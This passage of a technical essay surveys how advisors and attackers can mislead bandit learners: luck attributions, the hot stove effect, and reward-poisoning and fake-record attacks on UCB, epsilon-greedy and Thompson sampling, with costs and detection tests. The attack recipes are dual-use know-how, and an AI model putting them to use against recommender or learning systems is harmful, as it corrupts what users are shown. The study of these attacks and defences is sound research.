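The advisors seemed to understand what makes a story convincing. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current rate and understated the earlier one, which made their version of the record coherent. When the robot's story fitted well, the human advisors sent better-fitting stories too. They may also have made less extreme claims in those cases, but the evidence for this is weaker.

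Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, a receiver switches stories as soon as another one fits the data better. In Barron and Fries's experiment, adoption rose more gradually with fit. They scored each story from 0 to 1 by dividing its probability of producing the data by that of the best possible story, and estimated that an extra 0.1 raised the chance of adoption by only 3.2 percentage points. Their score also uses the exact rates the advisor named, whereas the adoption condition averages over all the rates the receiver thought possible. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that better-fitting stories persuade more, but does not establish the exact rule.

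In another comparison, some investors saw only the claim about the current rate, while others also saw the explanation for it. Adding the explanation made no difference on average, because good explanations helped the advisor and bad ones hurt. An advisor who attributes a win to luck may therefore do better to give no reason than to give one that contradicts the record.

### When the learner knows the motive

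In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic theory, a receiver judges a story without considering who is telling it. Economists who study cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs, usually assume a more suspicious listener. Since a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel began this literature, the listener has been modeled as considering what the speaker wants and which messages such a speaker would send in each situation. An advisor that always wants the learner to avoid the risky arm will call every win luck, whether or not it was. A learner that knows this learns nothing from the comment and should ignore it.

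If some advisors are honest, a comment that a win was luck gives the learner some information. Suppose the learner believes that one win in five is luck. Half of all advisors are honest and attribute a win to luck only when that is true, while the other half are hostile and do so every time. Out of 100 wins, the honest advisors comment on 10 of their 50, and the hostile ones comment on all 50 of theirs, 10 of them correctly. So 20 of the 60 comments are true, and a learner who hears one should raise its probability that the win was luck from 20% to 33%.

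Barron and Fries worked out what such a strategic listener would do in their game. If the advisor knows the truth and may be honest, the message can move the investor's estimate only within a limited range, and the supporting details have no effect. If the advisor knows no more than the investor, the message should have no effect. Their investors did not follow either prediction.

In a further treatment with 180 participants, Barron and Fries told investors each advisor's motive, which made the investors more sceptical but no more accurate on average. The advisors in this treatment knew the truth, and about 30% of the messages from those with a conflict of interest were truthful. Investors who knew the motive did better when such an advisor lied. They may have done worse when the advisor told the truth, though that difference was not statistically significant. Having investors form their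 own view first did not bring them closer to the truth either, nor did hiding the company's record from the advisor. The 2025 follow-up, planned for 720 participants, was to disclose the motive in the version where the advisor knows no more than the investor, so investors would have less to lose by ignoring a conflicted advisor.

A learner could also demand a better fit from an advisor it distrusts. If it required a story to fit at least 50 times better than the default, it would reject the luck explanation of the six results, but it would also reject that explanation from the same advisor when the first three wins really were luck. Schwartzstein and Sunderam warn that this kind of scepticism tends to make receivers respond less to data in general.

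### A second advisor

Suppose a rival advisor wants the learner to stay with the risky arm. It can call the three losses bad luck and say that the three wins reflect the arm's quality. This story also has a fit of 1/4 and would raise the estimate to 0.8. But either advisor can counter the other's story by saying that all six results were luck, which has a fit of 1 and leaves the estimate at 1/2. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally that if the receiver will consider any reading, and one persuader wants a higher estimate while another wants a lower one, competition can leave the receiver only with the belief they held before seeing the data.

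That does no harm here, because the six results leave the estimate at 1/2 anyway. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, the same competition would make the risky arm once again look equal to the safe one and discard everything the learner had found out.

A rival that only defends the constant win rate does worse, because the luck explanation already fits the results 35 times better than that model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that someone who wants the receiver to hold the right belief may do better with a false story that leads to it. The rival could say that an arm with a win rate of 1/2 was certain to produce this exact sequence, and that other arms were less likely to produce it the further their rates were from 1/2. The best-fitting story of this kind fits 64 times better than the constant rate, so it also fits better than the luck explanation, and it leaves the estimate at 0.5.

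An honest source may also be able to decide what data the learner gets. In Jain's (2023) *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, a sender who wants to help the receiver chooses how to generate the data, and a biased narrator then offers a competing interpretation. The receiver again adopts the model that fits better. The sender should reveal everything if there is no narrator, but when there is one, revealing everything can be worse than revealing nothing.

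Suppose a learner thinks the risky arm has a 60% chance of being good and will play it if that chance is above one half. The honest source runs a perfect test, which good arms pass and bad arms fail, so the probability of a pass is 60%. When the arm passes, the narrator claims that bad arms always pass this test and good arms pass only half the time, which would make the probability of a pass 70%. The learner adopts the narrator's account because it makes the pass more likely, lowers the chance that the arm is good to 43%, and leaves the arm. If the arm fails, the narrator agrees with the source, and the learner also leaves. It is therefore wrong 60% of the time, whereas without the test it would have played the arm and been wrong 40% of the time.

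A more lenient test works better. If it also passes half of the bad arms, the probability of a pass is 80%, and no explanation that would drive the learner away can fit a pass better. After a pass, the learner believes the arm is 75% likely to be good, so it stays. The learner goes wrong only when a bad arm passes, which happens 20% of the time.

Jain's example has the same structure: a researcher informs a voter about immigration policy, and a politician reinterprets the findings. The best design depends on the receiver's initial beliefs. In the example with the arms, the perfect test is safe if the learner initially believes the arm has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. If the learner already leans towards leaving, the narrator can get it to leave whatever test the source runs. Jain also finds that the narrator gains power as the receiver's trust in the honest sender falls. If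 trust is too low, every informative test can leave the receiver worse off than having no data.

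## How a low estimate turns into abandonment

A learner that underrates an arm tends to stop choosing it, so it gets no results that could raise the estimate. Overestimates are corrected because the learner keeps choosing the arm and seeing its results. Denrell and March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. It can occur without an advisor or faulty reasoning. An advisor who persuades the learner to dismiss early wins as luck only has to lower the estimate enough that the learner stops choosing the arm.

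Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. Other researchers have used it to explain how much risk company executives take and why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. It also affects online reviews. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, so a product with a bad early average gets few new reviews, and that average lasts longer than a good one would.

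### Trying an arm less often

Earlier theory assumed that a learner with a bad impression of an arm might avoid it altogether. Denrell shows that the learner's estimates are still biased downward if it only takes fewer samples. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all the payoffs. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% are below zero.

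The reason is dilution. Suppose the first two draws average +1, for a total of 2. Ten more draws with an expected value of zero spread that total over twelve draws, so the expected final average is 1/6. If the first two draws average −1, only one more draw follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. The bad start keeps more of its weight. In general, with $k$ first draws, $h$ further draws after a positive average, $l$ after a negative one and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected final average is

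$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

The bias therefore grows with the randomness of the payoffs. Denrell proves that for any payoff distribution, not just the normal, the average estimate is too low if better first impressions lead to larger samples and too high if they lead to smaller ones. A learner that sampled more after disappointing payoffs than after good ones would thus overestimate on average. The bias fades as long as the learner keeps sampling.

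Denrell finds that Bayesian learners, who take sample size into account, avoid the problem only on average. If the arms are distributed as the learners' prior assumes, the mean belief across all learners equals the prior mean, however they sample. But when both the prior and the payoffs are normal, and higher beliefs lead to larger samples, more than half of the learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean.

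The same split appears with the risky and the safe arm. Suppose a greedy learner correctly believes that the risky arm's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It leaves the risky arm with probability $\ln 2$, or 69%, although only half of such arms are worse than the safe one. The learners that leave have an average estimate of 0.36 and those that stay average 0.81, so the overall average is still 1/2. Most of these learners have a low estimate of the arm even though nobody has misled them.

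### How often a greedy learner leaves

In the running example, a greedy learner's estimate of the risky arm is below 1/2 exactly when the arm's losses exceed its wins, so only the lead (wins minus losses) matters. Each pull raises the lead by one with probability 0.6 or lowers it by one with probability 0.4. The learner abandons the arm when the lead first reaches −1.

Let $x$ be the probability that the lead ever drops one step below its current value. Either the next trial is a loss, or it is a win and the lead then has to drop two steps:

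$$x=0.4+0.6\,x^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct because the arm wins more often than it loses, so its lead tends to grow. Even without any advice, then, a greedy learner eventually leaves the better arm with probability 2/3. Learners that leave do so after five trials on average, and 60% of them leave after the first. The others stay and learn the true rate. Averaged over both groups, the long-run estimate for an arm that wins 60% of the time is about 0.45.

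Early wins make the learner less likely to abandon the risky arm. After three opening wins, its lead must fall four steps before it leaves, which happens with probability $(2/3)^4$, or about 0.20. If the advisor persuades the learner to erase those wins, the lead returns to zero and the probability of leaving returns to 2/3, which raises the expected loss over 1,000 rounds from about 20 wins to about 67. The learner doesn't leave as soon as it hears the comment, because its estimate is then 1/2 and ties go to the risky arm, but its lead is no longer large enough to keep it there through the next few losses.

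If the learner counts every win at half weight, it is certain to leave the arm eventually. Each win raises the lead by half a step, so the lead falls by an average of 0.1 steps per trial. The learner leaves after about eight trials on average. If it wins the first three trials, it stays for about 22 more. Leaving is also certain for any other permanent weight up to 2/3, the threshold at which the long-run ranking flips.

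### Returning to an arm without learning from it

It is much harder to make a UCB learner abandon an arm with a few comments. Suppose the learner wins its first three plays and the advisor persuades it to record them as losses, which is harsher than calling them luck. The arm's average is then 0, but its uncertainty bonus in round 4 is 0.96, above the safe arm's 1/2, so the learner keeps playing it and starts collecting wins. Even if a longer run of bad advice makes the learner leave, the arm's bonus grows until the learner eventually returns. Further trials then correct the error, provided the learner is counting results properly by that point.

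A discount that never stops is another matter. Suppose the learner counts every win at half weight, so that its estimate settles at 3/7, or about 0.43, while its bonus still counts every pull. It chooses the risky arm only when the bonus covers the gap of 1/14 between 3/7 and 1/2:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{14}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\le 392\,\ln T.$$

In a million rounds this comes to roughly 5,400 trials of the better arm. The learner spends the remaining rounds on the safe arm and gives up about 99,500 wins. The share of rounds in which it tries the better arm shrinks towards zero, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. This is abandonment, even though the learner never stops trying the arm entirely. UCB treats the better arm as it should treat an arm that wins 43% of the time, and it discounts the wins from each new trial as well.

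The number of trials depends on where the discount enters the calculation. If the learner counted each win as half a reward and took the plain average, that average would be 0.3. The gap to the safe arm would then be 0.2, and the learner would make only about $50\ln T$ trials, or 690 in a million rounds.

An advisor who needs quick results has little influence over a UCB learner. In the first case, the bonus is large enough to cover the gap until around round 3,000. A UCB learner with a permanent discount therefore loses almost nothing in its first 1,000 rounds, whereas most greedy learners with the same discount abandon the arm within a dozen.

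Recovery can also be slow. Suppose the advisor stops giving advice after a million rounds and the learner counts later wins in full. The learner soon tries the risky arm again, but if it loses, the estimate drops slightly and the bonus takes more than 40,000 further rounds to make up the difference. If it wins, the learner tries the arm again in the next round.

### Thompson sampling and the wrong starting point

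Thompson sampling lowers the chance of choosing an arm gradually as its estimate falls. When the learner that saw three wins followed by three losses accepts that the wins were luck, its belief about the risky arm changes from Beta(4, 4) to Beta(1, 4). A greedy learner would never choose the arm again. Under Thompson sampling, the chance of choosing it falls from 1/2 to 1/16, so the learner takes 16 rounds on average to try it again. If that trial is a win, the chance rises to 3/16.

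Thompson sampling also fails under a permanent half weight. The learner's belief narrows around 3/7, and draws above 1/2 become so rare that the number of trials grows only as about $140\ln T$ in the long run. This is fewer trials than UCB makes, and regret again grows in proportion to $T$.

If the bad advice stops, the learner is left with a wrong starting belief but a sound way of learning from then on. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on what such a belief can cost. They compare two Thompson samplers facing arms drawn from a true prior, one of which uses that prior and the other a wrong one. Over $H$ rounds their expected rewards differ by at most

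$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible gap between the arms' means. The total variation distance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any one event. The horizon appears squared because a wrong prior can shift the probability of any given course of play by at most $2H\varepsilon$, and an altered course of play can reduce the expected reward by up to $B$ in each of the $H$ rounds.

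For the three erased wins, this limit is too loose to be useful. The learner should believe Beta(4, 1) but instead has a uniform belief, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.47, and $B$ is 1/2 because the safe arm is known. With two rounds left, the formula allows a loss of 1.9 wins, although the learner can lose at most one. Over 1,000 rounds, the limit is below the largest possible loss only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2,000. The limit is useful for small errors and short horizons, such as a news site that can make only a few recommendations before the reader leaves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no limit this general could be much tighter, but their proof uses a case with far more arms than rounds. Errors may do much less harm in a problem with two arms.

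Over a long horizon, the data eventually correct a wrong prior if it gives the truth even a little probability, a condition called a "grain of truth". A uniform belief easily meets this condition for a 60% arm. The permanent discount is not corrected this way, because the learner misreads each new result.

The limit applies to learners whose choice probabilities change little when their beliefs change little. This includes Thompson sampling but not the greedy rule.

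### Pessimists and optimists

So far a single learner has made all the choices. Banihashem and colleagues study a sequence of people who each choose one of two arms after seeing all earlier results, as customers do with reviews. Each person rates an arm somewhere within a confidence interval around its average,

$$\hat\mu\pm\sqrt{\eta/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier trials and $\eta$ sets the width. Neutral people use the average itself, which makes the whole sequence behave like one greedy learner. Optimists use the top of the interval and pessimists the bottom. UCB corresponds to optimists whose $\eta$ grows with $\ln T$.

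Suppose everyone starts with $N_0$ free samples of each arm. People can abandon the good arm if its average starts only a little below its true rate and the bad arm's average never falls far enough to bring them back. This is much more likely than nearly all the good arm's samples turning out badly. Ten losses in a row on a 60% arm, for example, have a probability of only about one in 10,000. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for neutral people and two arms that are close together, the probability that nobody ever chooses the good arm is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so quadrupling the number of free samples only halves this lower bound.

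Pessimism does not prevent the failure. The same minimum holds if everyone is pessimistic, even to different degrees, provided that $N_0$ is large relative to $\eta$. This is again because of the hot stove effect. A pessimist's deduction for uncertainty shrinks for the arm that people keep choosing but stays the same for the arm they have left, so pessimism gives them no reason to return to it.

If agents' optimism $\eta$ stays fixed over time, the probability that they abandon the good arm falls exponentially as $\eta$ increases but never reaches zero, and regret still grows in proportion to $T$. This is why UCB's bonus has to keep growing.

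Not everyone has to be an optimist, however. If a share $q$ of people are optimists and the rest may be pessimists, regret for a given pair of arms is at most of the order of

$$T\,e^{-c\eta}+\frac{\eta}{q},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. When one person in twenty is an optimist, the second term is twenty times larger than when all are, but it does not grow with $T$ if $\eta$ is fixed. If the optimists' $\eta$ grows fast enough with $\ln T$, the first term stays small too, and the whole group's regret grows only logarithmically. The optimists try the good arm often enough for its average to become reliable, and even the pessimists then choose it. Forced trials can serve the same purpose for a single learner.

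This gives an adversarial advisor reason to discourage the optimists in particular. The theorem also assumes that everyone interprets the record correctly. The optimists' extra trials of the risky arm do not help the others if the others dismiss its wins as luck. If the optimists also discount the wins, they are in the same position as the UCB learner with its permanent half weight.

People who start from Bayesian beliefs fare no better if they choose greedily. Banihashem and colleagues show that the failures extend to people with incorrect Beta priors, as long as those priors have limited strength. Even when the priors are correct, meaning that the true rates are drawn from them, people may never try one of the arms. If they expect one arm to win 60% of the time and the other 45%, there is at least a 15% chance that nobody ever tries the second.

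Real customers often make several choices, so they have some reason to experiment for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make a fixed number of consecutive choices before the next person takes over. Each person plans those choices optimally, with a small penalty for each trial and the option to skip a round. If payoffs were certain, a first person with two choices who cared only about the better result would try both arms and show everyone which was better. With random payoffs and Beta beliefs, people still abandon the good arm with positive probability for any fixed number of choices, whether they care about their total, best or worst result. Letting each learner explore briefly and pass on its records therefore does not remove the risk.

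### When success is credited to the situation

In all these cases the misjudgement drives the learner away from an arm, but a misjudgement can also keep the learner on its current arm. Suppose a manager succeeds half the time and an advisor credits a strong team rather than the manager. To the manager, the team is luck that comes with the current job. The comment lowers the manager's opinion of their own ability, which they would take to any other job, so the current job looks better by comparison.

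Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, turn this into a bandit problem. A person's ability and environment are each either high or low, and their chance of success is $p_h$ if both are high, $p_m$ if only one is high, and $p_l$ if both are low. In every round the person either stays or moves to a new, randomly drawn environment, and they cannot return to one they have left. An able person in a poor environment and a less able person in a good one both succeed with probability $p_m$, so their results cannot distinguish the two cases, however long they stay.

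Let $q$ be the probability that the person gives to being able on entering the environment. If they care only about the next result and have learned that they succeed at the rate $p_m$, they move when

$$p_m\le q\,p_h+(1-q)\,p_l.$$

If the success rates are 80%, 50% and 30%, and good and poor environments are equally common, an able person in a poor environment succeeds 50% of the time and leaves only if $q$ is above 0.4. At $q=0.5$, they expect to succeed 52.5% of the time elsewhere, so they leave. If an advisor has lowered $q$ to 0.25, they expect only 46% elsewhere, so they stay. They would actually succeed 65% of the time in a random new environment, and 80% once they found a good one.

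More results from the same environment do not correct the mistake, because a 50% success rate is exactly what a less able person in a good environment should expect. Playing an overrated arm usually corrects the estimate, but this person keeps overrating the current arm while playing it in every round. Evidence from other environments could change their mind, but they do not expect to do better there.

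Overconfidence tends to correct itself. A person who overrates their ability blames each environment in turn and keeps moving, until repeated disappointments force them to revise their opinion of themselves. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that a less able person eventually settles in a good environment, while an able person may settle in a poor one. Any able person who starts with some doubt about their ability, however patient, can get stuck this way, because a few early failures may lower their confidence enough to keep them there. An unlucky run in the poor environment can still drive them out in time.

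The result depends heavily on the two mixed cases having the same success rate. If the rates differ, an able person who stays long enough eventually learns which case applies, though this could take a very long time if the difference is small. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq note that Heidhues and colleagues found overconfidence to be the more harmful error in a model where people stay in one environment and learn nothing about their own ability. Which error does more harm thus depends on whether the learner can leave.

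An advisor who wants to keep someone from leaving a situation therefore has a reason to credit that person's successes to the situation. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq suggest in their conclusion that an employer or partner might damage a person's self-esteem to make them less willing to leave, but they do not model this.

Bénabou and Tirole (2003) observe in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* that confidence usually makes people try harder, so teachers, managers and spouses normally gain by building it up. They explain the exceptions as battles for dominance. Someone who lowers a partner's confidence can gain real authority over joint decisions and steer them towards their own preferred projects, but the partner may then stop looking for good projects or put less effort into carrying them out. On this account, hostile luck attributions are most likely to come from someone who cares a great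 deal about which option the learner picks and little about how hard the learner works at it.

The listener in Bénabou and Tirole's model is as suspicious as the one in cheap-talk theory, so a belittling comment affects them only if the speaker may know something they don't, as a teacher may know how hard an exam was. Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish belittling someone from keeping quiet about good news. Both lower the other person's confidence, but an advisor who has withheld news of a success can still reveal it later, when the learner's effort is needed, while one who has called the success luck cannot take the remark back.

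## False reward reports and what they cost the attacker

If an advisor persuades a learner to record a win as a loss, the learner's average changes exactly as it would if someone had changed the reward from 1 to 0. Computer scientists have studied this kind of tampering in detail, and their results indicate what an advisor could achieve if the learner believed every comment, and how many comments it would take.

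Consider the UCB learner from the running example. If it enters every win on the risky arm as a loss, that arm's average stays at 0. The learner then tries the arm only while its uncertainty bonus is at least 1/2:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}\ \ge\ \frac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\le 8\ln T.$$

In a million rounds this comes to about 110 trials, about 66 of them wins. Accepting 66 comments as true therefore reduces the learner's total by almost 100,000 wins.

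The advisor has to repeat milder comments more often. A learner that counts each win as half a reward makes about 690 trials in a million rounds, so the advisor has to comment on about 414 wins. The attack cost, meaning the summed size of the changes, is 207, compared with 66 for the harsher comment.

The learner might instead delete the whole trial from its records when the advisor dismisses a win as luck, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of luck. Only the losses then remain, four for every ten trials, so the bonus shrinks more slowly. This learner makes about 276 trials, and the advisor has to dismiss about 166 wins. In all these cases, the number of comments grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

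### Altering rewards on their way to the learner

In the model of Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees each choice and its true reward, and can subtract from that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses but not the arms' mean rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that large commercial systems often match rewards to choices in one place and update the algorithm in another, so an intruder could alter the data in between.

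An attacker that did know the means could lower each better arm's reported rewards by slightly more than that arm's lead over the target. In the running example, subtracting 0.11 from every reward of the risky arm makes its mean appear to be 0.49. Any learner with logarithmic regret will then settle on the safe arm and try the risky one only about $\ln T$ times, up to a constant factor. The attacker has to alter rewards only in those trials. Raising the target's rewards instead would require changes in nearly every round, because the learner chooses the target that often.

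Without the means, the attacker has to work out the right amount from the data. A fixed deduction succeeds only if it exceeds the largest lead, which the attacker doesn't know. Jun and colleagues' attacker instead waits for each trial of a non-target arm and lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's average below the target's by a margin of $2\beta(N)$. Here $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried the target, and

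$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\ln\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}.$$

The constant $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and can be set to 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of each arm's true rewards stays within $\beta$ of its mean at all times. The margin therefore protects the attack against a later run of low rewards from the target arm.

This is enough to control epsilon-greedy. The target has the highest average whenever the learner makes a greedy choice, so the learner tries the other arms only at random. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the number of random trials grows logarithmically, and so does the attack cost. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, random trials would continue at a constant rate and the attack cost would keep rising with them. In a simulation with a shrinking $\varepsilon$ and two arms whose means differed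 by 0.1, the learner chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack.

### The cost of misleading UCB

A UCB learner may return to an arm with a low average because of the exploration bonus. The attacker therefore lowers that arm's average further, until it is $\Delta_0$ below the target arm's. In the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attack, an arm pulled $n$ times by round $t$ has a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$. This bonus can make up a gap of $\Delta_0$ only while $n$ is at most $9\sigma^2\ln t/\Delta_0^2$, so the learner soon stops visiting the arm. As in the hot stove effect, the low average then goes uncorrected because the learner avoids the arm, which also leaves the attacker with fewer rewards to falsify.

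For the theorem, let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which arm $i$'s mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't, and let

$$L=2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T.$$

If $T\ge 2K$ and $\delta\le 1/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner chooses the target in at least $T-(K-1)L$ rounds, at an attack cost of at most

$$L\sum_{i}(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)+\sigma(K-1)\sqrt{32\,L\,\ln\frac{\pi^2KL^2}{3\delta}},$$

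where the sum runs over the non-target arms. $L$ limits how often the learner tries any one of them. The first term pays for removing each arm's lead and opening the gap, and the second allows for noise in the averages.

Suppose the attacker's target is the safe arm, whose rate the learner now also has to learn. The lead of the risky arm is 0.1. With $\sigma=\Delta_0=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem gives these figures:

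| Rounds | Most trials of the risky arm | Highest attack cost | Expected wins lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 121 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 197 | 99,987 |

Increasing the number of rounds a thousandfold raises the limit on the attacker's cost by only 63%. Over the shorter run, that cost might exceed the learner's loss.

The attacker in this example has to report negative rewards, because it must push the risky arm's average more than 1/2 below that of an arm that pays 1/2, which means below zero. Jun and colleagues allow the attacker to change rewards by any amount. An advisor is more limited, because calling a win luck can reduce its counted value to zero but not below.

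### One large change or many small ones

When changes can be of any size, an attacker saves money by making them large. Return to the UCB learner that knows the safe arm's value. If the attacker wants it to stop after $n$ trials of the risky arm, the changes must add up to about

$$0.1\,n+\sqrt{2n\ln T}.$$

With 110 trials in a million rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 66, as before. With a single trial, the change is 5.4 on average, or 5.8 if that trial is a win. One implausible report, in which a win appears as a loss of almost 5, therefore changes the rewards by less than a tenth as much as 66 plausible reports combined.

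Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows $T$ can exploit this to reduce the cost to the order of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. They left open whether an attacker who does not know $T$ could do the same. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that such an attacker can, apart from smaller factors. The attacker makes the gap grow exponentially with the number of visits to a non-target arm, so the learner makes only on the order of $\ln\ln T$ such visits. The attack works against both UCB and Thompson sampling.

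Zuo also proves that no attack on these two algorithms can do much better. For two arms with normally distributed rewards and a large enough $T$, suppose an attacker of UCB spends less than

$$\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}-1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the means. Then, with probability 0.9, the learner chooses the better arm in more than one round in 26. The result settles how the cost grows, but it says little about ordinary horizons. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\sigma=1/2$, the expression is negative until $T$ reaches about $10^{29}$.

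Epsilon-greedy is harder to mislead in the long run. Zuo shows that the attacker's cost must grow at least as fast as $\ln T$, even when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/t$. The learner keeps trying arms at random however bad they look, so the attacker cannot prevent these trials with one large change to a reward.

### Attackers who know less

Jun and colleagues tailored their attacks to epsilon-greedy and UCB. Liu and Shroff (2019) developed an attack that adapts to the rewards and doesn't require knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Zuo reports that Liu and Shroff, and later another group, showed that an attacker can make any low-regret algorithm suffer regret proportional to $T$ at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$.

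An advisor with enough rounds doesn't need to know whether it is talking to a UCB learner or a Thompson sampler, because any competent learner will come to prefer the safe arm once the reported rewards make it look better. An attacker who knows the arms' means can calculate how much to subtract from the rewards, and one who sees only the true rewards can estimate it. If an advisor's comments lead the learner to count more than one in six of the risky arm's wins as losses, that arm appears to win less than half the time.

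The attacks in Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) need even less information, because they do not observe the learner. The attacker corrupts rewards during phases fixed in advance and keeps the altered rewards within the valid range. The cost against UCB is of the order of $K\ln T/\Delta_K^2$, where $\Delta_K$ is the distance between the target's mean and the lowest possible reward. This cost is small for a target like the safe arm, but it grows without limit as the target's mean approaches the lowest possible reward. An advisor could imitate such an attack by telling the learner beforehand to disregard the risky arm's rewards during certain periods.

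Algorithms built for adversarial bandits are also vulnerable, even though they don't assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), Ma and Zhou prove that an attacker can mislead any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. The learner chooses the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the attack cost is also a vanishing share of $T$. The attack works because these algorithms keep regret low as measured by the rewards they receive, even when those rewards are false.

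### Passing a statistical test

A learner might notice that an arm's rewards have changed. In Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, the first reward from each arm is genuine, and later rewards from the non-target arms drop sharply. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test for such changes. After each trial, the learner draws an interval extending $\beta$ on either side of the arm's average reward so far. If all the rewards came from one distribution, the intervals should have at least one value in common. If they don't, the learner declares an attack. The test raises a false alarm with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run.

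The test detected Jun and colleagues' attack with high probability in simulations with 10 and 30 arms. Whether another attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy can succeed undetected depends on the first reward from the first arm the learner tries. If that reward exceeds the target's mean by more than $\beta(1)$, any attack that escapes detection very probably fails. If it is below that threshold, Wang and colleagues construct an attack that very probably succeeds at logarithmic cost.

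Wang and colleagues' attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward of a non-target arm, starting with the first, so the results look like real draws from a worse arm. It can't do this to the first arm pulled, because it has no other reward to compare it with. It has to lower that arm's average within the tolerance of the detection test, and if the first reward is high, it may not be able to lower the average enough. Wang and colleagues also construct other learning algorithms that choose more randomly, against which an undetected attack almost always works.

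When rewards are wins or losses, the test gives little protection. With two arms, $\sigma=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is 1.56, more than the entire range of rewards. Suppose an attacker leaves the first 100 risky trials alone, 60 of them wins, and then turns every win into a loss. The test would need about 240 more trials to raise the alarm, but the UCB learner from the running example makes only about 200 more in a million rounds. Because the false losses make the learner try the risky arm less often, the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify and the test has too little data to detect the attack.

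A test designed for wins and losses would do much better. For an arm that wins 60% of the time, the probability of 20 losses in a row is about one in 90 million. But if an advisor dismissed every win as luck from the first round, there would be no such break in the record, because the learner would never have credited the arm with a win.

### Adding fake records

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add fake records to the learner's data. Similarly, someone who wants to damage a restaurant's rating can write false reviews but usually can't edit those of real customers. Each fake record names an arm and a reward within the valid range, and the learner cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

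If the risky arm has 60 wins in 100 trials, 50 fake losses lower its average to 0.4, and 500 lower it to 0.1. The attacker needs to get each rival's average below the target's, which takes few fake records when the target's mean is well above the reward floor and many when it is close to the floor. If the target's mean is far enough above the floor, the number of fake records needed against UCB grows only logarithmically with $T$. The attacker waits until a rival has enough trials for its exploration bonus to be small, then adds the fake records all at once or in batches with pauses between them.

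The success of an attack depends heavily on its timing. Zeng, He and colleagues used real ratings of ten films to test whether they could make UCB recommend the least popular one. Over a million rounds, UCB chose that film 99.68% of the time under the well-timed attack, but only 0.02% of the time when the same number of equally bad records arrived at random times.

The attack assumes that the learner gets genuine results only from the arm it chooses. If the number of honest results about the other arms grows in proportion to $T$, the attacker may have to add fake ones at the same rate. A friend who keeps playing the risky arm could supply these honest results, and the friend's help can be measured by how many more fake results the attacker needs.

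*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker further. The learner begins with a small log of past results, and the attacker can add fake records to it only before learning starts. Every later reward is genuine. The attack cost is the number of fake records. In the strictest version of the attacker's goal, UCB must choose the target in every later round.

If the target's mean is well above the floor, the cost is of the order of $K\ln T$. Very close to the floor, it rises to the order of

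$$T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}.$$

The attacker can no longer succeed just by making the rivals look bad, because no record can make them look worse than the floor. It also has to praise the target. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the target really pays nothing. To keep the target's average at $\rho$ after $T$ genuine failures, the attacker needs about $T\rho$ fake successes. Each rival then needs enough fake failures to bring its bonus below $\rho$. The total is about

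$$T\rho+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

A higher $\rho$ means more praise for the target and fewer complaints about its rivals. The sum is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake records go to the target. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that any attack close to the lowest cost must split its fake records this way.

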